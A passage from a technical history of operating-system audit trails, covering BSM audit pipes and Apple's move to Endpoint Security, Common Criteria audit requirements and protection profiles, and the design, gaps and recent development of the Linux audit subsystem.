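Apple released the code under a licence that let FreeBSD include it, and the TrustedBSD Project, which developed security features for FreeBSD, began adding it in January 2006. OpenBSM contains the file format, the tools and the audit daemon, but each operating system needs its own kernel code to generate the records. Mac users had to download the audit tools separately until Mac OS X 10.6, which installed them by default. Few people seem to have noticed the feature, which ilostmynotes called "a little-known goldmine"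 four years later.

### Audit pipes

Reading the Solaris trail as it grew was awkward. Sun Microsystems suggested a script that followed the end of the current audit file, passed new records to `praudit`, and watched for the daemon to start another file. The script could read only the events that the masks had selected for storage, so a site that wanted to watch every program start had to store a record of each one.

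FreeBSD and macOS solved this with audit pipes. An audit pipe is a special device that a program reads like a file, and the kernel delivers a copy of each selected record to it. Apple's *AUDIT(4)* explains that a program can set its own preselection for the pipe, so an intrusion detector can receive every program start while the trail on disk contains only logins and failures. Each pipe has a limited queue, so a slow detector can lose records without affecting the trail on disk.

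Audit pipes let a security product watch events on a Mac almost as they happened, but it could not prevent them, because BSM produces its record only after the system call has finished.

### The end of BSM on macOS

In 2021 Todd Heberlein, who had worked with Apple's BSM audit system some years earlier, noticed that its manual pages marked it as deprecated. Stone (2021), in *Future of Apple's BSM auditing*, replied for Apple that the company had announced Endpoint Security as BSM's replacement at its 2020 developers' conference.

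According to Apple's *AUDITD(8)*, Apple deprecated the audit subsystem in macOS 11.0 (2020) and disabled it in macOS 14.0 (2023). An administrator can turn it back on by copying an example file to `audit_control`, enabling the audit daemon as root and restarting the Mac. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *BSM audit can't work in macOS 14 Sonoma beta*, a developer reported that the audit command failed with an obscure error, and an Apple engineer confirmed that this was expected and that the subsystem was not completely gone.

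The manual also warns that an unnamed future version of macOS will remove the subsystem. Ennetix (2024), which sells monitoring software, guessed that this would happen by the end of 2024. The warning doesn't establish whether the newest macOS still contains BSM, so a site that depends on BSM should check before each upgrade.

### How Endpoint Security works

Apple introduced Endpoint Security in macOS 10.15 in 2019. Until then, many antivirus and monitoring products had installed their own code in the kernel, where a bug could crash the machine or let an attacker in. Endpoint Security lets these products run in user space and receive events from the kernel. Each such program, called a client, chooses which types of event to receive.

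A notification event tells the client about something that has usually already happened, such as a program starting or a file closing. The client does not reply. An authorization event requires a decision:

1. The payroll program makes a system call to open the March file.
2. The kernel holds the call and sends the client a message that identifies the program and the file and sets a deadline for the reply.
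3. The client replies that the kernel should allow or deny the request.
4. If the client allows it, the kernel continues with the call. If the client denies it, the kernel returns an error to the payroll program.

The client can only add restrictions. Its approval does not override permissions, so rlee still cannot open a file if the file's permissions deny her access. If several clients receive the same authorization event, any one of them can block the request.

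The deadline prevents a faulty client from holding up the machine indefinitely. It can vary between messages, and macOS terminates a client that misses it. A client that is slow to read notifications does not delay other programs, but the kernel discards messages when the client cannot keep up. Each message has a sequence number, so the client can tell how many it lost, but it cannot recover them.

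If no client is running, nothing is authorized or recorded through Endpoint Security, and programs continue under the ordinary access rules. An intruder who can stop the client, or overload it until it misses a deadline, removes both the protection and the record until the client runs again.

Apple also restricts who can write a client. The program needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to the developer and that forms part of the program's signature. It must also run as root, and the user or the organization that manages the Mac must approve its access. These rules make it harder for malicious software to pose as a security product. They also prevent an administrator from writing a small collector and installing it on the company's Macs without Apple's permission, which was possible with an audit pipe.

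### A trail for auditors or a feed for products

BSM keeps a trail that an auditor can search months later, if the masks selected the relevant events. Endpoint Security lets a product stop a malicious program before it runs, but any later investigation depends on what the product keeps. The product may keep only events that look suspicious, or store them in a format that only its own software can read.

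With BSM, the operating system's own daemon wrote the audit trail. A site that relies on an Endpoint Security client for its audit records adds that client to its trusted computing base, much as IBM mainframe customers did with their exits. The client should at least be easier to contain than a product with code in the kernel.

Apple has a strong case for the change where the aim is prevention, since an audit record cannot stop an action. In its deprecation notice, Apple gives no reason for also dropping the audit trail, and only directs applications that need a stream of security events to Endpoint Security. This does not help an administrator who had no such application and read the built-in trail directly.

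Endpoint Security has no general equivalent of BSM's return token, which records whether a system call succeeded. If file permissions prevent rlee from opening the payroll file, a product may see her attempt without learning the result. Ennetix points out that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the US military's configuration rules, and NIST often require records only of failed events. The company argues that a product cannot record whether a call succeeded because Endpoint Security consults it before the call runs, but it overlooks notification events, a few of which report failures, such as failed logins.

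Network activity is another gap. BSM can record when a program starts listening for network connections. In *Hi guys! Have some problems with MacOS Sonoma and Endpoint Security* (Denis), a user of the monitoring tool osquery asks where to find such events on macOS 14. Another participant replied that Endpoint Security offered no substitute, because Apple had exposed only the sockets that programs on the same machine use to communicate with each other. The Apple engineer in the developer forum suggested using a different framework, Network Extension, to build a proxy that all network traffic passes through, which is far more work than selecting a class in `audit_control`.

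The January 2024 edition of STIG Viewer's *Apple macOS 14 (Sonoma) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) still directed reviewers to confirm that the audit daemon was running and that `audit_control` existed. To pass, an administrator had to turn on a subsystem that Apple had disabled and planned to remove. The rule's text in Tenable's *The macOS system must enable security auditing* lists indications of success or failure among the details an audit record may need.

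Tenable's *3.1 Ensure Security Auditing Is Enabled* also recommends keeping the audit daemon until Apple removes it, on the ground that Endpoint Security applications come from third parties and the daemon is the only such logging built into macOS. This is slightly overstated, because since macOS 13 Apple has included `eslogger`, a command-line tool that prints Endpoint Security notifications as text. But `eslogger` records only while someone keeps it running, and the site has to store and protect the output.

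## Audit in the Common Criteria and operating-system protection profiles

Apple acquired its audit subsystem to meet the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which had replaced class C2 of the Orange Book. CAPP follows the Common Criteria, which 18 governments had adopted by 2004 (Shankar, Kirch and Ratliff, *Achieving CAPP/EAL3+ Security Certification for Linux*, 2004). Since July 2002, the US government had required products that process security-critical data to be evaluated under this standard.

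### Separating features from assurance

An Orange Book class fixed both what a system could do and how thoroughly evaluators checked it. A manufacturer that wanted credit for the audit alarm of class B3 also had to minimize the complexity of its trusted computing base. The Common Criteria separate functions from assurance. One part of the standard is a catalogue of functional components, which are short requirements with codes such as FAU_GEN.1. Another part lists assurance components, and seven evaluation assurance levels combine them into packages, from EAL1 (functional testing) to EAL7 (formal verification).

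A protection profile selects functional components for one kind of product and usually sets an assurance level. Many components contain blanks or lists of options, which the profile's author can complete or leave to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then writes a security target, a document that states what its product does, and evaluators check the product against it. The part of the product that enforces these requirements is roughly what the Orange Book called the trusted computing base.

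A profile's author can therefore require an alarm without requiring a minimal design. But an Orange Book rating of C2 or higher showed that a product kept an audit trail, and a Common Criteria certificate alone does not, because a security target may conform to several profiles or to none. A buyer now has to read the security target, which is public, to find out.

### The six audit families

The catalogue's security audit class, FAU, has six families. The table describes them as defined in CC:2022, the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, and matches them with the Orange Book's requirements.

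| Family | What its components cover | Orange Book ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (FAU_GEN) | Which events the system can record, the contents of each record, and the link to a user | C2 events, fields and individual accountability |
| Selection (FAU_SEL) | Choosing which events to record, by user, object, type of event or other attributes | C2 selection by user, B1 selection by security level |
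| Review (FAU_SAR) | Reading the trail in a usable form, keeping other people out, and searching or sorting it | C2 restriction on who may read the trail, and C2 selection by user |
| Analysis (FAU_SAA) | Automated searches for possible violations | B3 monitoring of accumulated events |
| Automatic response (FAU_ARP) | Action when the analysis finds a possible violation | B3 notification and least disruptive action |
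| Storage (FAU_STG) | Where the trail is, how the system protects it, and what happens as it fills up | C2 protection of the trail, with no ancestor for a full trail |

FAU_GEN.1 addresses which "other security-relevant events" to record, a question the Orange Book had left to manufacturers and evaluators. Components throughout the catalogue list their own events, graded as minimal, basic or detailed. For example, changing the audit configuration is a minimal event, reading the audit trail is a basic event, and the search terms used to read it are recorded at the detailed level. A profile author who chooses the basic level includes the minimal and basic events of every component in the profile. The author can instead choose "not specified" and list the events by hand.

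Like class C2, the component requires only that the system "be able to" generate these records, so an administrator can turn off most recording.

The catalogue has separate components for pre-selection (FAU_SEL.1) and post-selection (FAU_SAR.3), so an author can require one, both or neither.

The analysis family goes further than the Orange Book. FAU_SAA.1 applies fixed rules to an accumulation of events, much like the B3 alarm. FAU_SAA.2 compares users with their past behaviour and gives each a suspicion rating, an idea close to Anderson's 1980 prototype. FAU_SAA.3 looks for single events that suggest an attack, and FAU_SAA.4 looks for known sequences of events, which may involve several people. The last two do not depend on FAU_GEN, so the data they examine can come from somewhere other than the audit trail.

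The response family is less strict than the B3 requirement it derives from. FAU_ARP.1 leaves the list of actions blank, and an author could presumably fill it with only a message to the administrator.

### The storage components and their new numbers

CC:2022 added a component at the start of the storage family and moved the others down by one.

| Requirement | Older number | CC:2022 number |
|---|---|---|
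| Store the records on the system itself, send them to another machine over a protected channel, or use another stated location | None | FAU_STG.1 |
| Protect the trail from unauthorized deletion, and either prevent or detect unauthorized modification | FAU_STG.1 | FAU_STG.2 |
| Do the same, and preserve a stated amount of the trail through a full disk, a failure or an attack | FAU_STG.2 | FAU_STG.3 |
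| Take a stated action when the trail exceeds a limit | FAU_STG.3 | FAU_STG.4 |
| Take a stated action when the storage is full | FAU_STG.4 | FAU_STG.5 |

FAU_STG.4 therefore refers to a full audit trail in an older profile, but to one that is only filling up in a newer profile. In the same edition, the editors replaced FCS_CKM.4, a component for destroying cryptographic keys, but avoided this kind of confusion by leaving its number unused so that readers could compare editions. The storage family's name also changed, from "Security audit event storage" to "Security audit data storage".

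Both sets of numbers will remain in use for some time. According to a summary of the transition rules by the evaluation company atsec (2023), a new evaluation that conforms exactly to a profile can follow the old edition until the end of 2026. A new evaluation under CC:2022 can still use a profile written for the old edition until the end of 2027.

The choice to prevent or detect modification determines whether the audit trail is tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. The component covers only unauthorized changes, so an administrator with permission to edit the trail can do so without violating the requirement.

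For a full trail, the catalogue offers three answers. Suppose the clerk rlee opens the March payroll file when no space is left:

- If the system ignores audited events, she opens the file and leaves no record.
- If it prevents audited events, it refuses her request. Only a user with special rights can continue, for example to free some space.
- If it overwrites the oldest records, it records her access and destroys evidence of something earlier.

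The author can add other actions, such as halting the machine. The component is titled "Prevention of audit data loss", but two of its three standard options lose audit data. A certificate that lists this component therefore shows only that the manufacturer stated a response. The standard does not settle the practical dispute over whether a site should stop work or lose records.

### CAPP and LSPP in 1999

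The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (CAPP, 1999) to provide features and assurance equivalent to those of C2. CAPP uses the basic level of audit, with small changes. The system must be able to record every request for access to a file or other object covered by its access rules, whether or not it allows the request. It must also be able to record logins, changes to permissions, changes to the clock, use of an administrative role, and reading of the audit trail itself. The system may omit the user name from the record of a failed login, as the National Computer Security Center's advice also allows.

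CAPP requires both pre-selection and post-selection by user, whereas C2 required only one. It also removes some of the catalogue's choices. The system must prevent modification of the trail, not just detect it. It must warn the administrator when the trail reaches a set size, and it must be able to block all auditable actions except the administrator's when the trail is full. A manufacturer may offer other settings as long as blocking is one of them.

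Under CAPP, NSA accepted that a power failure would probably destroy audit records still in memory, and required the developer to document the likely loss and show that it was as small as possible. Shankar and colleagues slightly overstate this requirement when they describe CAPP as requiring that audit records never be lost.

CAPP's larger limits come from its assumptions. NSA meant it to protect against "inadvertent or casual attempts" by cooperative users to breach security, not against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile, which excludes the threat that led Gligor to recommend a separate auditor. A system can therefore satisfy CAPP even if its administrator can erase the audit trail.

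The Labeled Security Protection Profile (LSPP) succeeded class B1. NSA derived it from CAPP, adding mandatory labels and B1's requirement to include them in the audit trail. sec-certs' *Labeled Security Protection Profile, Version 1.b* gives the profile's assurance level as EAL3, the same as CAPP's. Under the Orange Book, moving from C2 to B1 had also meant closer examination of the design and code. With features now separated from assurance, a manufacturer could add labels without moving to a higher assurance level. The US scheme archived the profile in September 2007.

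### The 2010 operating-system profile

In June 2010, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified its *Operating System Protection Profile (OSPP)* (2010), which three employees of atsec had written. The profile raised the assurance level to EAL4, with an added requirement for correcting flaws. It has a mandatory base and optional extended packages. Audit remained in the base, but with different requirements from CAPP's.

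| Subject | C2 | CAPP | OSPP base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files | Opening and deletion | Every request, allowed or refused | The same, with refusals also listed separately |
| Choosing events to record | By user, unless the system offers this in searches | By user | By user, type of event, outcome and object |
| Searching the trail | By user, unless the system offers this before recording | By user | No requirement |
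| Modification of the trail | Protection required | Prevention | Prevention or detection |
| Warning before the trail is full | No requirement | Alarm to the administrator | An action that the manufacturer states |
| Full trail | No requirement | Ability to block auditable actions | Ignoring events, blocking them or overwriting old records |

Some of these changes reflect the use of central log servers. The 2010 Common Criteria profile lets a system pass its records to another trusted machine, which can count as an authorized reader of the trail. The system must still protect any records it holds locally while the server is unavailable. The manufacturer must list other conditions that could cause records to be lost, such as a broken connection to the server, and state how the system responds.

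If a log server already has a copy, overwriting the oldest local records does little harm, and the server can provide the search tools. But OSPP allows the weaker options even without a log server. A standalone machine could therefore discard new records when its disk was full and still conform to OSPP, but not to CAPP.

The catalogue makes the B3 alarm available to every profile through its analysis and response families, but neither CAPP nor the OSPP base includes either family. A certificate for either profile therefore gives no assurance that the system will alert anyone to a suspicious record.

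### From accountability to diagnosis

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs Common Criteria evaluations in the United States, worked with BSI on a joint successor, the *General-Purpose Operating System Protection Profile*. NIAP's own later profile for general-purpose operating systems gives audit a different purpose from CAPP, whose policy was to hold users accountable for their actions. The NIAP profile's accountability objective is to give administrators information to help them discover unintentional problems in the system's configuration and operation and find their cause. According to the profile, sending event information immediately to another system can also help a site respond to a break-in.

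This profile's threat model is more realistic than CAPP's. It covers attacks over the network and by compromised applications, and it allows for malicious software that acts as the user. It still assumes a trustworthy administrator and hardware platform, both of which are outside the evaluation. After a break-in, the copy of the audit trail on another system may be the only reliable one, and its safety depends on a machine that the certificate does not cover.

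The profile also requires "exact conformance", which broadly means that a manufacturer cannot add its own requirements to the evaluation. This makes certificates easier to compare, but a manufacturer with an unusually strong audit mechanism gets no credit for the parts that the profile omits.

Sites have to turn such requirements into settings. ATO Pathways' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems*, a third-party catalogue of these settings, includes Linux audit rules that record successful file creation and both successful and failed deletion. Without rules like these, a certified system may not record deletions even though it can.

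Audit became a separate option for separation kernels, which divide a computer into isolated compartments, much as Digital's VAX kernel did. The draft of certMILS's *MILS Platform Protection Profile Security Audit Module* adds audit to a base profile for these kernels, so a manufacturer can leave audit out of the evaluation and still conform to the base profile. Leaving it out keeps the trusted code small, but an Orange Book evaluation at C2 or above would have required it.

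### The certified configuration and the one people run

Shankar and colleagues acknowledge "much skepticism" about the technical value of certification, partly because evaluators examine a narrow configuration that few sites use. Their own evaluation of SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 8, which obtained a CAPP certificate in January 2004, supports part of this criticism. It covered an isolated network of IBM servers and excluded the X Window System, which provides the graphical display, and every login method except passwords. Customers had to install an extra package and follow a special security guide.

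CAPP also assumes that every system the server communicates with is under the same management and security rules. A payroll server that exchanges data with an outside bank would therefore not meet CAPP's assumptions, even if its own settings matched the certified ones.

The effect on audit depends on the change. Adding a graphical display does not alter the kernel code that records rlee opening a file, although it adds software that an intruder might exploit. Changing the login method is more serious because Linux takes the login identity in its audit records from the login software. If an unevaluated login module sets the wrong identity, the audit trail will attribute every later action to the wrong person. The claim that few sites run the certified configuration is plausible but hard to test, since certification does not involve counting them.

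Supporters of certification can reply that it led companies to fund audit features that everyone then received. Linux had no audit subsystem that fully met CAPP, so IBM and SUSE built one for the certificate. The evaluation also uncovered a fault in memory separation on one of IBM's server lines. The correction made the kernel's memory inaccessible to user programs, which protects any audit records queued there. These claims come from employees of the companies that sponsored and developed the product, who had an interest in defending the expense, but the code and corrections were public.

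Novell's *Understanding Linux Audit* is better evidence that the benefits spread to ordinary users. It documents a CAPP-compliant audit framework in openSUSE, a free, general-purpose Linux distribution, and explains that such a framework is an important requirement for certification. Apple's certification also brought BSM to ordinary Mac users, although Apple later disabled it.

The reply holds for the audit mechanism but less well for its default behavior. By default, openSUSE only logs a warning when the audit backlog exceeds its limit, and the audit daemon stops recording when the disk is full. Novell says an administrator can configure the system to shut down in either case. General users therefore received the software funded for certification, but with default settings that let work continue without being recorded.

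## The Linux audit subsystem since 2003

The effort to certify Linux produced two audit subsystems. SUSE and IBM built the Linux Audit System (LAuS), which SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 8 used to pass its CAPP evaluation but which never became part of the main Linux kernel. Rik Faith of Red Hat wrote a smaller framework that was merged into the main kernel, and Linux still uses it.

### LAuS

LAuS had a loadable kernel module that recorded system calls, an audit daemon that read the records from the special file `/dev/audit`, and tools for searching the trail. When the daemon started, it passed its rules to the kernel, which tested each event itself and so spent no time copying unwanted records to user space.

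Shankar and colleagues explain that SUSE wanted no slowdown on machines that did not use auditing, and as few changes as possible to a kernel that already carried more than 1,500 extra patches. Linux already checked at the start and end of every system call whether a debugger was tracing the program. The LAuS developers added a flag for audited programs to the same check, so other programs did no extra work.

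The developers could describe most system calls in a table of arguments. One exception was `ioctl`, a general-purpose call for sending commands to devices. Linux supported well over a thousand of these commands, and different commands sometimes shared the same number. The developers recorded only the security-relevant commands that an ordinary user could issue. They justified this on the grounds that the terms of the evaluation let root do anything, including turn off auditing. The audit trail therefore omitted some actions that only an administrator could take.

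The way LAuS copied arguments could also, in theory, make a record differ from what the kernel did. For the next version of its server, SUSE moved recording into the individual system-call functions. It had also considered recording at the security hooks in kernel 2.6, where modules such as the access-control system SELinux decide whether to allow an operation. These hooks are the closest thing in Linux to Anderson's reference monitor, so they look like the natural place to record.

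The difficulty is that a hook handles an access check, not the user's whole request. Renaming a file requires one check on the old directory and another on the new one, and the rename can still fail after both succeed. The Multics routine had a similar limit, since it logged deletions before they happened. SUSE would also have had to rewrite much of LAuS and its evaluation documents.

### Faith's lightweight framework

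Faith (2004), in *[PATCH][RFC] Light-weight Auditing Framework*, set out to add system-call auditing with as little overhead as possible and without repeating what SELinux already did. One part of his code carried messages from any kernel component to user space. The other part, which an administrator could switch off, collected details about system calls. Faith let a component such as SELinux make most decisions about what to record. He stated that the framework would run alone but was not designed to provide CAPP functions without another security component.

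The two designs had a common origin. In the opening comments of *auditsc.c*, the source file for system-call auditing, Faith credits his interception method to a 2003 patch by Olaf Kirch of SUSE, who worked on LAuS. Faith avoided the copying problem by taking path names from the copy that the kernel makes for its own use.

The Linux news site LWN reported in *The lightweight auditing framework* (2004) that a test release of Red Hat's Fedora already contained the framework. LWN expected it to be included in kernel 2.6.6, and it was.

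### The 2004 debate

That August, developers discussed on a mailing list whether to combine Faith's framework with LAuS and a third system, Snare. Abbey (2004) replied to Kirch in *Re: Auditing - Snare, LAuS, SELinux*, speaking only for himself as a self-described low-level contributor to Snare. The two agreed on much, including that the kernel should discard unwanted events before copying them to user space. Snare still did some of this filtering in its daemon, however, so that administrators could use more flexible search patterns.

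Kirch wanted an audit system that did not depend on SELinux, because a site might prefer another security module or none. Abbey understood that Faith's code already allowed this. Kirch also disliked that the framework sent an event to user space in pieces. If the daemon switched files between two pieces, the request could end up in one file and its outcome in another.

They had a stronger complaint about calls that fail early. If rlee tries to use `chroot`, which changes the directory a program treats as the top of the file system, the kernel refuses because only root may do this. It refuses before reading the directory's name, so the name never appears in the audit record. Faith had done this deliberately, because text that the kernel never used could be misleading. Abbey replied that the US security manual for defence contractors required detailed records of failed attempts on security-relevant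 objects, and Kirch thought that CAPP did too.

As a compromise, Kirch proposed that the kernel save each argument when copying it for its own use. If a call failed before the kernel had copied an argument, the audit code would fetch that argument at the end of the call. This would have kept the reliable copy wherever one existed, but it meant adding a test to a heavily used kernel function, which Kirch expected many developers to oppose.

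Despite these objections, Kirch called Faith's code "a foundation we can build upon". Biege, a colleague at SUSE, favoured adding LAuS code to it to create a single, community-maintained subsystem that met the Common Criteria. He admitted that he did not know the implementations well enough to compare them.

SUSE's code was not merged into the kernel. Kirkland (2006), in *audit-1.1.3 and SuSE 10.0 (with FC4 kernel)*, attributes this to "a few hurdles" without naming them. But the copyright notices in `auditsc.c` include IBM for 2005 and 2006, so IBM, which sponsored LAuS, also contributed to the framework that replaced it.

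Kernel developers were still discussing early failures 21 years later. In a message forwarded by Briggs (2025), in *[RFC] audit reporting (or not reporting) pathnames on early failures in syscalls*, the kernel developer Al Viro explains that `openat2`, a newer call for opening files, checks its options, copies the path name, reserves a handle and then looks for the file. If the options are invalid, the call fails before the kernel has copied the path name, so the audit record lacks it. If the program already has too many files open, the call fails after the copy, and the record includes the name.

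Viro wanted to reserve the file descriptor before copying the path name, which would remove the name from audit records of the too-many-files error. He saw three options: keep the existing order permanently, copy names as early as possible throughout the kernel, or let developers change the order freely. He preferred the last because the name is irrelevant to this kind of failure, but he asked what audit users needed. Nobody had documented the order, so an investigator could not rely on finding a path name in the record of a failed call.

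### The path of one event

In the current kernel, a system call reaches the audit trail as follows:

1. When a process starts, the kernel normally gives it an audit context, a block of memory for collecting details.
2. At the start of a system call, the kernel stores the call's number and its first four arguments in the context.
3. During the call, the kernel adds details as it uses them, such as path names and the identity of each file it finds.
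4. At the end of the call, the kernel tests its rules against the context. If a rule selects the event, or another part of the kernel has asked for a record, it builds the audit records.
5. The kernel puts the records in a queue, and the program continues.
6. A kernel thread called `kauditd` sends the records to the audit daemon, `auditd`, through a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and user space.
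7. The daemon writes the records to disk and can pass copies to other programs.

According to the kernel documentation, the function `__audit_syscall_entry` stores a system call's details only if the process received an audit context when it started. A process without one can therefore run for months without producing system-call records.

*Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa et al., 2022) points out that the queue can overflow if programs make calls faster than the daemon takes records, because the daemon works separately from the audited programs. An administrator can choose how the kernel responds, and one option is to halt the machine.

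### Rule lists and file watches

The kernel keeps several lists of rules and tests each at a different point.

| List | When the kernel tests it | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `task` | A process starts another | Exempting a busy service account from system-call auditing |
| `exit` | A system call ends | Recording access to a file, or failed calls |
| `io_uring` | An operation submitted through io_uring ends | Recording input and output that programs request through shared queues instead of separate system calls |
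| `filesystem` | The kernel collects details of a file | Ignoring files on a chosen kind of file system |
| `user` | A user-space program submits a record | Discarding messages from a chosen program |
| `exclude` | The kernel is about to create a record | Discarding all records of a chosen type |

The kernel applies only the first matching rule in a list. If a site puts a `never` rule for a backup account above an `always` rule for the payroll file, it will have no record of that account opening the file.

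A file watch is a rule in the `exit` list that names a file or directory and the kinds of access to record. The kernel converts the path to an inode number, which identifies the file on disk, so the watch also works if someone opens the file under another name. As with BSM, the kernel checks the access requested when a program opens the file, not each read or write. If directory permissions prevent rlee from reaching the file, the kernel never finds the inode and the watch does not match. To record such attempts, a site needs a broader rule for calls that fail with a permission error.

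Until version 4.0 of the audit package, a single file watch made the kernel examine every system call. Since then, the tools have attached watches only to the calls that could affect the file. The linux-audit project, which publishes the package, describes this change as a measurable improvement for the whole system.

### Records that need no rule

Some records come from other parts of the kernel. When SELinux denies access to a file, it creates its own record and marks the system call for auditing, so the trail also shows the program and user involved, even if no audit rule covers the file.

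Trusted user-space programs, such as those that handle logins, can submit records through the same netlink socket if they have the `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE` capability. The kernel adds the sender's process ID, user ID and login user ID to each record. A faulty login program can therefore report an event incorrectly, but it cannot make the record appear to come from another process.

Kernel developers have not applied this principle consistently. Fanotify lets a user-space program allow or refuse access to files. Until Linux 6.18, the kernel discarded records of fanotify's decisions unless the administrator had loaded at least one audit rule, even an unrelated one. Moore (2025), in *[GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20250926*, made the kernel record these decisions by default, as it does events from other security components.

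### Four records from one open

Suppose the administrator kmoss, whose account number is 1002, logs in, uses `sudo` to become root, changes to the directory `/srv/payroll` and types `cat march` to display the March file. The machine has this rule:

`auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F path=/srv/payroll/march -F perm=r -k payroll`

It covers calls by 64-bit programs that open the file for reading, and labels the resulting event `payroll` so that an investigator can search for it. The trail would then contain four records like these, which have invented values and omit some fields:

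```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1772442840.270:48213): arch=c000003e
  syscall=257 success=yes exit=3 a0=ffffff9c a1=7ffd3c1e2a4f a2=0
  items=1 ppid=4177 pid=4201 auid=1002 uid=0 euid=0 tty=pts1 ses=12
  comm="cat" exe="/usr/bin/cat" key="payroll"
type=CWD msg=audit(1772442840.270:48213): cwd="/srv/payroll"
type=PATH msg=audit(1772442840.270:48213): item=0 name="march"
  inode=13871 dev=fd:00 mode=0100640 ouid=1001 nametype=NORMAL
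type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1772442840.270:48213):
  proctitle=636174006D61726368
```

The brackets contain the time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:14:00.270 UTC on 2 March 2026, and the event's serial number, 48213. Records from different events can be interleaved in the file, so search tools use the time and serial number to collect this event's four records. Serial numbers start again when the machine restarts. A log server that receives trails from several machines also needs each machine's name.

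The SYSCALL record shows that call 257, which is `openat` on this type of processor, succeeded and returned file descriptor 3. Its argument `a1` is the memory address of the file name. The name itself is in the PATH record. Because `cat` used the relative path `march`, an investigator has to add the directory from the CWD record to get the full path. The PATH record also gives the file's inode, permissions and owner at the time.

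The value `uid=0` shows that `cat` ran as root, while `auid=1002` is kmoss's login identity. The session number, `ses=12`, distinguishes this login from any other he had open. A site that reuses account numbers must know who held 1002 in March 2026 to identify the person, unless the daemon adds account names as it writes the records.

The PROCTITLE record holds the command line in hexadecimal, with a zero byte between the words. It decodes to `cat march`. The kernel saves this text the first time it needs it and then reuses it, which has caused errors. When systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, launches a service, the new process briefly has a temporary name in brackets. If an audited call occurred then, every later record from the service would carry the temporary name. Briggs's patch *audit: free proctitle in context so it can be set by fork* clears the saved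 text when the process loads its real program. Briggs (2026) reports that the maintainers accepted a revised version for testing in August 2026.

### Start-up

The kernel can produce audit records before `auditd`, the daemon that writes them, has started. If the machine boots with the option `audit=1`, the kernel gives every process an audit context from the beginning and keeps records until `auditd` connects. Without the option, services that start before auditing is on may never receive a context. When no daemon is connected, the kernel also copies records to the ordinary system log, where they lack the audit trail's protection.

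Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's audit code, distinguishes two queues in *audit: improve audit queue handling when "audit=1" on cmdline*. The hold queue keeps records while the daemon is absent, and the retry queue keeps them during brief communication failures. The queue handling took several attempts to get right. An earlier fix, *audit: make sure we don't let the retry queue grow without bounds*, addressed machines where no daemon ever connected and the retry queue kept growing.

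Even a large queue did not prevent losses. In March 2017 Steve Grubb, who maintains the audit daemon, started a Fedora machine with the queue limit raised from 64 records to 8,192. When he logged in, the kernel's counter already showed 73 lost records, although the audit trail held only 644 events from that start-up. The system log contained no warning, although a setting should have produced one. Moore had seen the same count a few days earlier and had assumed that his own experimental changes had caused the losses.

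Grubb found the fault in kernels as old as 4.5 but not in Red Hat's 3.10 kernel, which lost nothing with the smaller limit. The losses had therefore continued through several releases without either maintainer noticing. Moore planned to fix version 4.10 and later, but did not think the fault serious enough to fix in older kernels. It could be serious for an investigator, because services that an intruder has altered often first run during start-up.

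The kernel also receives its audit rules late, because a user-space program loads them from files. Until that program runs, the kernel records only events that need no rule. Version 4.0 of the audit package moved rule loading to a separate service from the one that logs events, according to linux-audit's *Releases*. The logging daemon can therefore be running without the rules being loaded.

In July 2026 a user reported on the linux-audit list that file-watch rules written with `-F path=` or `-F dir=` would not load on their system if the file or directory did not exist yet. The manual advises administrators to replace the older `-w` form with these. One example was a directory for failed logins, which is in temporary storage and appears only after the first login.

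### Containers

The kernel uses namespaces to give each container its own view of files, process numbers, networks and sometimes accounts, so identifiers repeat across containers. Ten containers on a host may each have a root user, a process numbered 1 and a file called `/srv/payroll/march`.

The kernel writes the host's process and account numbers in audit records, which avoids part of the confusion between containers, but it records path names as the process inside the container used them. If two containers run `cat march` under the same host account, the records may differ only in the process number and the numbers that identify the file on disk. An investigator then has to establish which container each process belonged to, perhaps months after it ended.

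The login identity often does not help, because the service that creates the containers usually starts with the machine and has no login identity for them to inherit. When kmoss asks this service to start a container, the new processes descend from the service, not from his session, so their `auid` is unset. The shared payroll service caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

Records of how a container started can also lack important details. The newer system call for creating processes, `clone3`, takes most of its settings, including those that create new namespaces, from a block of memory. The SYSCALL record contains the block's address but not its contents. In July 2026 Ricardo Robaina proposed an additional record with some of the missing settings. Moore (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] audit: add CLONE3 auxiliary record to log process cloning* quotes the proposal.

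A more direct solution would be an identifier that the container service sets once and all the container's processes inherit, as they do a login identity. Mickaël Salaün's *[PATCH v3 3/12] security: Add LSM_AUDIT_DATA_NS for namespace audit records* only adds namespace information to records from security modules, whose existing data types could not carry it. Red Hat's *Linux Audit* listed "maybe container support" among the plans for version 4.2 of the audit package, but the July 2026 announcement of that version does not mention it. For now, a site needs the container service's logs to connect most audit records to a container, and those logs must be as well protected as the audit trail.

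### The code in 2025 and 2026

Kernel development has been steady but modest. Besides the fanotify correction, Linux 6.18 gained records for systems that run several security modules at once, each with its own labels. Moore's *[GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20260203* (2026) added port numbers to the records of network packets, making it easier to identify the service a packet was meant for.

Other changes fixed how the kernel handles audit rules. Moore's *[GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20260513* (2026) applied the lock on audit rules to two commands that had bypassed it. A month later, Moore's *[GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20260615* (2026) contained three patches for Linux 7.2. One let administrators remove a rule about a program file after the file was deleted, and another fixed a deadlock that could leave the kernel waiting for itself indefinitely.

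Overhead remains a concern. To produce CWD records, the kernel saves the current directory whenever it collects a path name. Torvalds (2026), in *Re: [GIT PULL] audit/audit-pr-20260410*, pointed out that when many processes share a directory, their processors compete to update the same counter, and he asked Moore to look at the problem. An investigator needs the current directory only when a program uses a relative path, as `cat` did in the payroll example.

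The user-space package has changed more. Version 4.1.4, from March 2026, stopped the daemon from blocking while it handled disk-space alerts (Grubb, *audit-4.1.4 released*). Previously, a slow response to an alert could keep the daemon from taking new records while the system was short of space.

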